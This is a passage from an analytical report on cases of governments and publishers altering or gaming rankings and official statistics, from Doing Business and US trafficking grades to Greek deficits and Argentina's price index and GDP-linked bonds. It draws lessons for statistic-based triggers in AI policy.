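### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

The August 2019 draft of the 2020 edition of *Doing Business* ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second most improved. Djankov, who by then was a director in the Bank's research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. According to one manager, he argued that first place would not be credible while Jordan was under economic and social strain. An employee whom the team sent to Jordan found that the country's data were correct, so the team raised Saudi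 Arabia's score instead. It gave Saudi Arabia an extra point for legal rights and reduced the estimated time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed that country's data too, though this did not affect its overall rank.

Djankov said the idea had come from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who both denied it. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for a lot of advice, some of it on subjects that *Doing Business* measured, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that this advice would significantly raise the country's ranking. He therefore had his own reasons to want Saudi Arabia in first place on the list, since that would make both his prediction and the advice look good.

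Other employees saw a wider conflict of interest in these contracts. After China's disappointing 2018 result, the Bank's leaders had worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects to improve its results. Members of the *Doing Business* team said the Bank's advisers had lobbied them on behalf of those advisers' client countries. Machen and colleagues warned that governments might seem to be buying better ranks. An organisation that certified countries' AI safeguards and also sold advice on how to pass would have the same conflict.

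In Azerbaijan's case, the pressure lowered the score. Djankov suspected that the government had improperly influenced the private contributors who supplied the data. An internal check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had the team leave out three. He also brought forward a change in how the ranking measured the protection of minority investors, after learning that it would reduce Azerbaijan's score. The country's score fell by nearly two points, and it lost its place on the list of top improvers. Several employees thought he bore a grudge against Azerbaijan, but he maintained that his decisions had made the report more accurate.

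Djankov may have had good reason to be suspicious, and a publisher needs a way to set aside data that a government has corrupted. But he relied on an unwritten rule, the "Uzbekistan Protocol", that others on the team did not recognise as an established principle. Without written criteria, it was hard to tell whether he was protecting the data or abusing his position.

The known improper changes affected four countries in two editions, a small number for a ranking of about 190 economies. However, the World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) describes a review of data changes that staff made after a particular stage of production. If an adviser had persuaded the team to credit a doubtful reform before that stage, such a review would not have found it.

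The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021 and published the first edition of its successor, B-READY, in October 2024. B-READY scores countries separately on regulations, public services and how easily firms can operate in practice, and gives no overall rank. It surveys firms as well as experts, and the Bank releases detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. Governments no longer have a single headline figure to fight over, and the firm surveys should be harder for a few managers to alter. But a law could still tie money to any of the separate scores, and governments would then care about that score just as much.

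### Chile and the effect of honest changes

A score can also change in a way that looks political when nobody has applied pressure. In January 2018, less than three months after the Bank published China's altered rank, its chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Chile's rank had fallen under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet, but Quartz quoted Romer as saying that "business conditions did not get worse" by the measures the Bank had used before. Many readers suspected political bias, partly because Augusto Lopez-Claros, the economist in charge of the indicators, had once taught at the University of Chile. He called the claim that the changes to the measures had targeted Chile "wholly without merit".

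Romer soon retracted part of what he had said. The World Bank's *Statement January 18, 2018* (2018) quotes him as saying he had not meant to give the impression that he suspected political manipulation. He still thought the changes in method had misled people about Chile.

Other calculations support Romer on this point. The Center for Global Development, an American research organisation, recreated the rankings for 2006 to 2018 with a consistent method and set of countries. It attributed Chile's rises and falls to changes in method, with almost no change in the country's laws or policies. Romer's own recalculation partly reversed the political pattern in the rankings. Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018) reports that under the old method, Chile would have dropped substantially under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and then stayed roughly level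 during her second term.

The Bank also commissioned an outside audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, compared the original survey answers from Chile and 12 other economies with the scores in the 2015 to 2017 editions. They found no manipulation and thought that every major change of method had a sound economic reason. Some changes had large effects, such as a new way of scoring insolvency law that raised Chile from 31.5 to 47 on that topic and a revised measure of access to credit that lowered it from 68.8 to 50.

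Eight of the 11 changes reduced Chile's scores, but most of them reduced other countries' scores too. Relative to the average economy, Chile's overall score lost 0.1 points from the changes in the 2015 edition, gained 0.1 in 2016 and lost 0.4 in 2017. Morck and Shou call these effects very small, but small effects can still change a country's rank. China gained seven places from less than one point. Chile's rank also depends on the countries just above and below it, and a comparison with the world average gives little information about them. Changes that look neutral against that average could therefore have lowered Chile's rank by several places, and a trigger based on rank would have treated the drop as a real decline.

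Morck and Shou were right to separate these changes from manipulation in their audit, but they were too confident about the Bank's safeguards. They wrote that the Bank's reviews made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate a single country's scores. Eight months earlier, managers had manipulated China's scores in an edition that the audit did not cover. Romer later argued in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the WilmerHale findings showed he had been right to worry that the rankings were easy to manipulate. The findings do support that worry, but they provide no evidence that anyone manipulated Chile's scores.

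### Trafficking ratings and American diplomacy

The World Bank needed the goodwill of the governments it ranked, but its ranking did not directly impose sanctions on them. The US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons report, which grades governments on how well they fight forced labour and sex trafficking, can lead to sanctions. The department also manages relations with the countries it grades. The grades, from best to worst, are Tier 1, Tier 2, the Tier 2 Watch List and Tier 3.

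Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the government of a Tier 3 country can lose American aid, apart from humanitarian and trade-related aid. The United States may also vote against loans to it from the IMF and development banks. The president can waive some or all of these penalties in the national interest. The Watch List rule is closer to a true trigger, because a country that spends two years in a row on the list must move to Tier 3 unless it earns a better grade or the president grants a waiver of up to a year. This second waiver requires evidence that the country has a written plan to make significant efforts and is devoting enough resources to it.

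Specialists in the department's trafficking office recommend the grades, but the diplomats responsible for each region can object, and the secretary of state has the final say. In 2015 Reuters reported, based on interviews with more than a dozen sources, that the specialists had disagreed with the diplomats about 17 countries that year and won only three of the disputes, when they usually won more than half. According to the sources, the other 14 countries, including China, Cuba, India, Mexico and Uzbekistan, received better grades than the specialists wanted.

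Malaysia was the most controversial case. The specialists wanted to keep it in Tier 3, partly because trafficking convictions had fallen from nine in 2013 to three in 2014. Malaysian authorities had also found dozens of suspected mass graves of migrants. But the United States was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with Malaysia and other countries. In June 2015 Congress barred the president from using new negotiating powers for deals with Tier 3 countries, and in July the State Department moved Malaysia up to the Watch List.

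The department denied that politics had affected the grades. Its spokesman said that final decisions followed "rigorous analysis and discussion" among the trafficking office, the regional bureaus and senior leaders. The under secretary in charge of the trafficking office answered "No, no, no" when asked whether the department had upgraded Malaysia to help the trade talks. Some diplomats thought the specialists were too inflexible about countries whose cooperation the United States needed. The specialists could have been wrong about some of the 14 countries, so the final grades in the disputes they lost were not necessarily false. Malaysia's upgrade is more suspicious because it removed an obstacle to a major American goal while one of the main measures of the country's performance was getting worse.

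GAO's *Human Trafficking* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, examined 82 cases in which a country's tier had changed and found that most of the country reports did not explicitly explain why. The State Department had also posted its evidence for waivers late, putting the evidence for the 2014, 2015 and 2016 reports online only in September 2016. GAO did not assess whether any country was in the right tier, so its audit neither confirms nor refutes the Reuters account.

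The specialists' independence also depended on who led their office, so it could change even if the formal rating system did not. John Miller, who ran the office from 2002 to 2006, told Reuters that he had insisted on making the ranking decisions there. Diplomats who disagreed had to appeal to the deputy secretary of state, who "rarely overruled" him. The office had no confirmed head from November 2014 into 2015.

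Making the penalties more automatic does not remove this problem as long as officials still choose the grade. In 2024 Vietnam reached its time limit on the Watch List, and an American official explained that it had to move either up to Tier 2 or down to Tier 3, as NTD's *State Department Highlights Efforts to Combat Human Trafficking* reports. The State Department moved it up, despite new allegations from the human rights group Project 88. Vietnam may have earned the upgrade, but removing the middle grade gives diplomats more reason to defend the higher one. In *The State Department’s Trafficking in Persons Report*, the Congressional Research Service expected that two laws from January 2019, which somewhat reduced the department's discretion, might put more countries in Tier 3.

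According to ATEST (2025), an American alliance of anti-trafficking groups, the government also cut the office's staff sharply after they finished the 2025 report. ATEST says many of those who left were experts who wrote the report or assessed options for sanctions, and it doubts that the office can keep producing a report of the same quality. If the US government graded countries on how well they protected AI chips from smuggling, its specialists would probably face similar objections from colleagues who wanted to sell chips or win an ally's support.

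### India's response to its democracy ratings

In March 2021, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2021* (2021) lowered India's score from 71 to 67 out of 100 and its status from Free to Partly Free. V-Dem classified the country as an "electoral autocracy" around the same time. The Indian government called the Freedom House report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced", according to Rediff's *MEA slams US report that downgraded India to "partly free"* (2021). The foreign minister dismissed the ratings' publishers as "self-appointed custodians of the world".

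Officials took the ratings more seriously in private. openDemocracy's *Inside India’s battle to control the democracy narrative*, an investigation based on internal documents, describes a 2020 presentation by Sanjeev Sanyal, then an adviser at the finance ministry. Sanyal warned that poor democracy scores could lower India's World Bank governance scores and, in turn, its credit ratings, making government borrowing more expensive. India's top civil servant had already set up a committee in early 2020 to track 32 global indices and find ways to improve the country's position. Officials responded to the financial risk even though no law made the ratings a trigger.

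Part of the response was public criticism that anyone could check. Sanyal and Arora (2022), in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, examined ratings from Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a British research firm. The EIU uses opinion polls to answer some of its questions, but they fairly objected that the latest available poll for India dated from 2012, so the country's score had since relied on experts alone. They also had reason to question the cut-offs between categories. Under Freedom House's table, two more points for either political rights or civil liberties would have raised India's 2021 total to 69 and kept it in the Free category.

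Some of Sanyal and Arora's other arguments are weaker. They mock a V-Dem measure of direct voting on which India and the United States score zero and Cuba scores higher. But that measure is not one of the five components of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, so it cannot explain India's fall on that index from 0.695 in 2013 to 0.444 in 2021. General pessimism among experts probably does not explain most of the fall either. The survey of V-Dem's experts by Marquardt and colleagues suggested an effect of about 3 per cent of the scale, while India's score fell by 25 per cent of it.

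The Business Standard's *EIU declined India's offer to use govt data for Democracy Index* reports that Indian diplomats in London also asked the EIU directly how it calculated its Democracy Index and offered to supply data. The EIU declined the offer. Both the question and the offer were legitimate, and the EIU could easily refuse. The government's own staff sometimes agreed with the critics. The Reporters' Collective's *Revealed When Officials Admitted India's Rule of Law and Democracy Are Failing* quotes a law ministry paper that said India's investigating agencies had "become politicised".

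Other actions are harder to defend as criticism of the ratings' methods. According to openDemocracy, officials twice got questions about India's democracy ranking blocked in the upper house of parliament. Article 14's *India’s Demotion to Electoral Autocracy Is Fair* reports that the chairman of that house also stopped an opposition member from asking about V-Dem's findings. Blocking these questions did nothing to correct the ratings and made it harder for Indians to discuss them.

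The government may also have sought a rating of its own. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that officials had asked the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, to prepare a democracy index. The Wire's *Govt Hires ORF to Make New Democracy Ratings Index* quotes a spokesperson for NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, as saying that it was not developing one. A second index could be a useful check on foreign experts if its method were open and its authors independent. But if a law let a government choose which index to use, a government with a favourable index would not need to influence the publisher of an unfavourable one.

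The most serious concern is the safety of the people who provide the judgements. The Reporters' Collective found that the government had tracked down seven researchers in India who had contributed to the EIU's index and named them in its files. The Collective does not report that officials took any action against them. V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, told openDemocracy that two Indian professors had asked to leave V-Dem's international advisory board because of harassment by the ruling party and its supporters, and that one of them had more or less been forced out of his university. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but the pressure he describes could discourage other experts from taking part.

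Sanyal and Arora want the World Bank to demand more transparency from the organisations whose ratings it uses, and they complain that these organisations reveal too little about who their experts are. Publishing the experts' names would let outsiders check their qualifications and political ties. In a country whose government resents its score, publishing the names would also show officials and their supporters whom to pressure.

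## Cases of official statistics altered or attacked

A government that produces a statistic itself doesn't need to persuade an outside publisher to change it. It can report a false figure, change how its statisticians calculate the figure, or remove the statisticians. Officials in Greece, Argentina, China and the United States have between them done all three, although there is no evidence that anyone altered a number in the American case.

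### Greece and the 3 per cent limit

EU rules limit a member country's budget deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. Meeting the limit was one condition for adopting the euro. Countries also had to stay within it afterwards, although the other governments had a lot of discretion over enforcement. Greek officials compiled Greece's deficit figure.

Greece adopted the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of less than 2 per cent for 1999. In 2004 a new government ordered an audit, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, then put the 1999 deficit at 3.4 per cent and found deficits above 3 per cent in every year from 1997 to 2003. The earlier figures had left out a lot of military spending and overstated the surpluses of social security funds. By then Greece had been in the euro for almost four years, and the EU had no procedure for removing it.

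The next revision was much larger. In October 2009 another new government raised the forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of GDP. Some of the increase reflected a recession and an optimistic forecast rather than falsification. But the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) also found "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009", according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics*. A Council decision published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records that Eurostat would not validate the Greek data because of "significant uncertainties".

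A change of government exposed the problem both times. New ministers can blame a bad figure on their predecessors, so they have less reason to hide it. They also have a reason to exaggerate it, so it mattered that Eurostat checked the new figures.

In August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, became head of ELSTAT, Greece's newly independent statistical authority. That November, Eurostat published a corrected 2009 deficit of 15.4 per cent, up from 13.6 per cent, the news agency MNI reported. Nearly ten of the twelve percentage points between the first forecast and the final figure had already been disclosed before Georgiou arrived. His correction still meant that the government had to cut the deficit by 7.3 points instead of 5.5 to reach its 2010 target of 8.1 per cent.

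Critics accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsher spending cuts, and prosecutors charged him. In 2017 a court cleared him of what his lawyer called "the serious charges", Courthouse News reported, but convicted him of violating his duty. According to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* (2023), his offence was sending the corrected figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board.

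Xafa (2025), an economist who supports Georgiou, describes his treatment in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*. In an earlier article, Xafa pointed out that the European code of practice for statistics gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing statistics. That is a strong objection to the conviction, because a board with a vote on the deficit figure could choose to understate it.

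Another court convicted Georgiou in 2017 of "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements damaging to somebody's reputation. In May 2023 Greece's Supreme Court annulled a ruling that had upheld this conviction, Amstat News (2023) reported. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights had found that Greece violated his right to a fair trial in the duty case. The Greek government challenged that judgment in June and withdrew the challenge in July, and Georgiou asked the Greek courts to reopen the case.

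The European judges ruled on the fairness of the trial, not the size of the deficit. The European Commission said in 2017 that it had full confidence in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards. Greek statisticians who followed the case could still see that correcting a false number can lead to more than a decade in court.

### Argentina's consumer price index

Argentina's government had a financial reason to report low inflation, because it had issued a lot of debt that grew in line with the consumer price index. If prices rose by 20 per cent a year but the index rose by only 10 per cent, a debt of 100 pesos would grow to 161 pesos after five years instead of 249, about 35 per cent less.

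In early 2007 Argentine officials removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Her replacements changed how staff compiled the index. Official inflation then stayed around 10 per cent for several years, while private economists, and later researchers who collected prices from online shops, often estimated actual inflation at above 20 per cent.

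The manipulation of INDEC's price index was never much of a secret. INDEC employees protested in public, and the government fined economists who published their own estimates. Bondholders who knew the index was wrong still received payments based on it because their contracts used the official figure. An automatic trigger would have the same weakness unless the law specified what to do when the official figure lost credibility.

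The IMF was slow to act. Picken (2023), a High Court judge in London, recounts in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* that the IMF began demanding better price and GDP data in June 2011. It censured Argentina in February 2013 and warned that the country could lose the right to borrow from it. A new Argentine government suspended the price index in December 2015, after almost nine years of bad figures, and started a new one the next year. The IMF then lifted its censure.

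### The securities that paid when growth was high

Argentina also had debts that depended on its GDP, and the dispute over them was about a change in how GDP was calculated, which the IMF had demanded. After defaulting in 2001, the government offered its creditors new bonds worth far less than the old ones. Some creditors thought its growth forecasts were too low, so it added securities that would pay extra if the economy did better than forecast.

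Popplewell (2024), a judge of the Court of Appeal in London, sets out the terms of the securities in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*. A table in the contract gave a GDP level for each year from 2005 to 2034. The securities paid for a given year only if GDP was above that year's level, GDP grew faster than the table implied, and total payments had not reached 48 per cent of the securities' face value. Holders then shared 5 per cent of the GDP above that level.

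The size of the payment was therefore graduated, but Argentina owed nothing if growth fell even slightly short of the required rate, however far GDP was above the level in the table. By 2023 Argentina had paid about $10 billion in total, but nothing for 2009 or 2012, when growth was too low.

The figures used constant prices. INDEC valued each year's output at 1993 prices to remove the effect of inflation. The choice of base year affects measured growth because prices do not all change together. For example, if the output of mobile phones is rising quickly, GDP will grow faster when statisticians value phones at an old, high price than at a newer, lower one. A new base year also brings new data and a new list of what to count. Argentina's measured growth for 2008 was 6.76 per cent with 1993 as the base year and 3.10 per cent with 2004.

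In March 2014 INDEC published GDP for 2013 with 2004 as the base year. In figures released later that year, 2013 growth was 2.93 per cent. This was below the 3.22 per cent threshold implied by the table, so in December the government announced that it owed nothing for 2013.

The contract had anticipated a new base year. It said that each level in the table should then be multiplied by

(GDP for that year at the new prices) / (GDP for that year at 1993 prices).

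Argentina calculated this ratio once, for 2012, and applied it to every later year. Multiplying all the levels by the same number leaves the growth between them unchanged, so the threshold stayed at 3.22 per cent. The investors said that the ratio had to be recalculated every year. If T is the level in the table, N is GDP at the new prices and P is GDP at 1993 prices, their version of the first condition is

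N > T × N/P, which is the same as P > T.

The new prices cancel out here and in the growth condition, so the securities pay exactly when they would have if Argentina had kept 1993 as its base year.

Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring for the government, agreed with the investors in 2014 and put the adjusted growth threshold at about 1.38 per cent. That implies growth of about 4.8 per cent at 1993 prices, a figure INDEC never published.

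| Calculation for 2013 | Growth | Threshold | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 prices throughout | about 4.8% | 3.22% | Yes |
| 2004 prices, threshold adjusted once | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
| 2004 prices, threshold adjusted every year | 2.93% | about 1.38% | Yes |

In April 2023 Picken found that the contract clearly required a new adjustment every year, so Argentina owed all holders of the euro securities a total of about €1.3 billion for 2013. He did not find that Argentina had falsified its GDP, that it should have kept the old base year, or that it had timed the change to avoid paying. The investors had argued that Argentina acted in bad faith, but only in case they lost on the wording. Picken wrote that it was unnecessary to decide the bad faith claim, and undesirable given how serious the allegation was.

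The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024. BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reports that the UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case that October. Collecting the money has taken longer. In June 2026, *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reported that a settlement with other creditors had removed an obstacle to resuming talks about the judgment.

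Similar claims over one year's growth rate are still in court in New York more than a decade later. A judge let the securities' trustee pursue at least $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025). Hedge funds whose earlier case had failed on a procedural condition sued again in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026).

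### Local figures in China

China's ruling party has long judged local leaders partly by economic growth, and for many years local governments also compiled much of the data. Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) reports that Chen Qiufa, governor of the north-eastern province of Liaoning, told the provincial legislature in January 2017 that city and county officials had made false claims about government revenue and other data. Fortune (2017) reported that they had inflated revenue by at least 20 per cent, and Chen said they had wanted to advance their careers.

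Liaoning's residents probably lost money. According to AsiaNews' *Liaoning economic data in falsified (and throughout China)*, Chen said that the central government had reduced its transfers because of the false figures. Chen also cited a National Audit Office document, quoted in Wu's *Liaoning admits to falsifying data* (2017), which said that the deception had "misled the central government's judgment" and affected people's livelihoods through fiscal transfers.

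Suppose the central government topped up each province's revenue to 150. A province that raised 100 but reported 120 would receive 30 instead of 50, so overstating its revenue by 20 per cent would cost it 40 per cent of its transfer. The officials responsible might have moved to better jobs before anyone noticed. A government may therefore misreport even when false figures would cost its population money.

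The central government knew about the problem well before the admission. SHINE's *Liaoning lies expose woes of collecting financial data* reports that its inspectors warned Liaoning about the "prevalence of economic data fraud" in 2014. National auditors described the methods in 2016. Chen spoke only after a vote-rigging scandal had brought down many of the province's officials, including its former party chief. He had taken over the provincial government in 2015, after the years in question, so he could blame other people, as the new Greek ministers could. Lower past figures would also make later growth look better.

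False figures were also found outside Liaoning. Caixin Global's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) reports that auditors had criticised cities and counties in Chongqing, Yunnan, Jilin and Hunan for inflating their revenue. It is harder to say how inaccurate provincial GDP was, because the 20 per cent in Chen's admission applied only to revenue. For years, however, the provinces' GDP figures had added up to more than the national total.

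The central government responded by having the National Bureau of Statistics calculate provincial GDP itself, which Asia Times (2017) expected to take until 2020. The bureau began with the figures for 2019. This took the calculation away from local officials whose careers depended on the results. The same problem remains at the national level, because the national government has its own growth target.

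### The dismissal of the American labour statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the figures "rigged" without providing evidence, according to the legislative news service Legis1. Trump's reputation for managing the economy depended on the monthly job figures, although no tax or benefit rose or fell automatically with them.

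The accusation does not fit how the Bureau works. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (American Statistical Association, 2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. Revisions are also routine. Many employers answer the survey late, so the Bureau publishes a first estimate and corrects it over the next two months. A large revision can mean that the first estimate was poor, but it doesn't suggest that anyone falsified it.

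The Bureau then went a year without a confirmed head. Bloomberg Law's *White House Pulls Antoni's Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025) reports that the White House withdrew its first nominee, E.J. Antoni, because he did not have the votes. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 in a single 51–47 vote on dozens of nominees. Lucia Mutikani of Reuters describes him as a career economist who joined the Bureau in 2015 and had been on leave to work at the White House. The Miami Herald reported that he had told senators he was committed to the Bureau's independence.

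There is no public evidence that anyone altered a published figure before or after the dismissal. The Bureau has continued to publish bad news. On 4 December 2026, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

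The November report is better evidence of independence than the downward revision of 911,000 jobs announced in September 2025, because it was bad news for the president who had appointed the commissioner. The revision covered the year to March 2025, most of which fell under President Biden, so it gave the new administration little reason to object. The November report makes crude manipulation look unlikely, though the true figure could still have been worse.

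Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department chief economist, thinks whistleblowers would expose any meddling with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, she argues that lost trust and resources might do more damage in the long run, and says cuts have "knee-capped" the Bureau. She is probably right about the cuts, because a smaller survey would make a trigger based on it less reliable even if all its staff were honest.

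Her confidence in whistleblowers may be justified for the United States, which has a free press and many economists who study the Bureau's data. But exposure does not always lead to correction. INDEC's staff told the public what was happening, and the agency kept publishing false inflation figures for years.

### Why a change of method is hardest to police

A false report contradicts something that an auditor can find, such as a tax receipt, a bill for a submarine or a price in a shop. Auditors may take years to look, and a government may ignore them, as in Liaoning, but there is a true figure to compare with the reported one. The dismissal of a statistics official is usually public, so people know when to start watching later figures, even if its effect on them is hard to see.

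A new method often produces a better statistic and has expert support, as it did when INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, changed the base year for GDP. International guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years, and Argentina's was 20 years old. The IMF believed that the old figures overstated GDP and had been asking for a 2004 base year since 2011. If Argentina had refused, it would have broken its obligations to the IMF and kept a less accurate statistic.

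The evidence about Argentina's motives is also ambiguous. In August and September 2013, finance officials budgeted for a payment on the securities the following year, which suggests that they were not yet planning to avoid one. In 2016, under a new government, the official growth figure for 2013 fell further, to 2.3 per cent, so the original 2.93 per cent does not look artificially low. This second piece of evidence is weaker, however, because the new government would also have had to make any payment.

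INDEC had already published figures for the first three quarters of 2013 at 1993 prices, and it had the fourth-quarter data but did not publish them. An honest statistician could have switched to the new basis in either 2013 or 2014, but Popplewell found that Argentina would have owed the payment for 2013 if INDEC had finished that year on the old basis and switched in 2014. The IMF had set a deadline of March 2014 for the new figures, but it took that date from Argentina's own timetable.

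Argentina's lawyers argued that investors needed no further protection because the law already prevented the government from making the choice improperly or irrationally. Popplewell agreed that this reduced the danger, but not that it eliminated it. When several choices are reasonable, a government can pick the one that saves it money without breaking the rule. A law that forbids only bad-faith manipulation would therefore miss many of the method changes that matter. The officials who make those changes may sincerely believe they chose the best method.

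Alternatively, the trigger could keep using the old method, which is in effect what the London courts required. This would stop the government from changing the result by choosing when to switch methods. Popplewell thought continuing the old series would not be unduly difficult or expensive, and White House economists had suggested a similar approach for such securities in 2004.

The drawback is that the trigger depends on an increasingly outdated picture of the economy. Argentina's expert described a hypothetical year in which GDP fell by 10 per cent on the new basis but grew by 3.3 per cent on the old one, so the country would have to pay during a severe recession. The investors' expert fairly called these figures extreme, since the gap of 13.3 percentage points is almost four times as large as any in the comparisons going back to 1950. But the actual gap for 2008, more than three points,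 would be enough to decide whether most triggers acted.

An AI tax that rises with unemployment could run into the same difficulty. In US statistics, anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. If AI left millions of people with only a few hours of paid work a week, statisticians might have good reason to adopt a stricter definition of employment, which would raise the unemployment rate and therefore the tax. A government that opposed the tax could ask for several more years of testing first, and it would be hard to show that the request was dishonest. If Congress instead wrote today's definition into the law, the tax might not respond to the kind of job loss it was meant for.

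## Cross-country studies of reform, gaming and falsified figures

The altered figures in Greece, Argentina and Liaoning are well known because somebody exposed them. These cases can't show how many other governments alter their figures, or how many respond to a rating by making real improvements. To find out, researchers have compared large numbers of countries, cities and schools, most of which have had no scandal.

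### Law schools and the idea of reactivity

The word "reactivity" comes from research methods. In 1957 Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, called a measure reactive if it changes the thing it measures, as a weigh-in does if it makes people start a diet. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007) applied the idea to public rankings in *Rankings and Reactivity*, using more than a hundred interviews with deans, other administrators and professors about the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools.

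Many of the reported responses were lawful and did little for legal education. The ranking rewarded high admission test scores, so schools moved scholarship money from the applicants who needed it most to those with high scores. At the time it left out part-time students' scores, so some schools steered weaker applicants into part-time courses. It also counted the share of graduates in work, and some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

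Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40 per cent of the score, but few respondents knew much about most of the schools they rated. They could easily use a school's previous rank as a guide, so a fall in rank one year could lower its reputation score the next.

Interviews like these show what kinds of response occur, but not how common each is, and there was no comparable group of unranked law schools. Many deans also detested the ranking and had reason to blame it for unpopular decisions, but people rarely invent embarrassing stories about their own employers. A few schools also went beyond gaming. In 2011 Villanova and the University of Illinois disclosed that their law schools had reported inflated admissions data.

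### Trafficking grades and new criminal laws

Ratings can also change national law. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's human trafficking grades, which can lead to sanctions. The department's report covered 82 countries in 2001 and more than 180 a decade later, so Kelley and Simmons could compare when countries inside and outside the report made trafficking a crime. Countries were more likely to do so once the report included them, and even more likely if they were on the Watch List.

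The main weakness is that the State Department began by adding countries where it had evidence of many victims, and such countries had more reason to pass a law anyway. Members of a 2000 UN treaty were also under pressure to criminalise trafficking. Kelley and Simmons controlled for influences like these, but they could not control for differences that nobody had measured. The effect of public shame is also hard to separate from that of possible sanctions.

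A new criminal law is a real achievement, because prosecutors can do little without one. But it doesn't show that fewer people were trafficked, and hardly any country has reliable counts. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, up from 24.9 million in 2016. These estimates give no sign that dozens of new laws led to a large fall. They also don't show that the grades failed, since the total might have been higher without them.

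### How governments responded to Doing Business

Governments took the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, whose data Bank managers altered for China, very seriously even though the Bank could not use it to impose sanctions. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) searched the English-language press for 2016 and found senior officials from 26 countries discussing the ranking. In half of those countries, officials publicly committed to a target rank. Russia, for example, aimed to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

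Doshi and colleagues tested whether the ranking changed laws, using data from 134 countries on four measures of how hard it is to start a business. The World Bank had published some of the data since 2002 but first ranked every country in 2006, so reform should have sped up then if the ranking itself mattered. The researchers controlled for each country's existing level, income, political system and World Bank loans, and for the general trend.

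They found a break in two of the four measures. The cost of starting a business fell by about 5 per cent more than the trend implied, and the number of procedures by about 2 per cent more. In their model, each year's level depends partly on the previous year's, so these effects would eventually grow to about 15 and 9 per cent. The other two measures, the days needed and the minimum capital, showed no clear break.

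Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, and the evidence for them is fairly weak. Both results are statistically significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. Every country also entered the ranking in the same year, so anything else that encouraged deregulation after 2006 could have produced the same pattern. However, governments already knew their figures before 2006, and some may have reformed early, which would make the ranking's effect look smaller than it was.

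The best evidence that governments were aiming at the score comes from the 51 countries with committees that used the *Doing Business* data to plan reforms. These countries carried out 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and gained about 1.03 places in the ranking per reform, compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees chose reforms strategically. But the researchers did not know when the committees began, so they could not check whether a country's results improved after it set one up. Governments that were already good at choosing reforms may have been more likely to set up committees.

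Governments said they wanted a better rank to attract investors, so Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All of them read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy, including 7 per cent growth and 10 per cent unemployment. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

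Investors who saw the rank of 30 scored 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. But they scored only 0.15 points higher than those who saw no rank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap therefore came from the bad rank lowering scores. This suggests that, at least with investors, a bad rank hurts governments more than a good one helps them. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the rank stood out beside only four other facts, whereas real investors also read news, visit factories and risk actual money.

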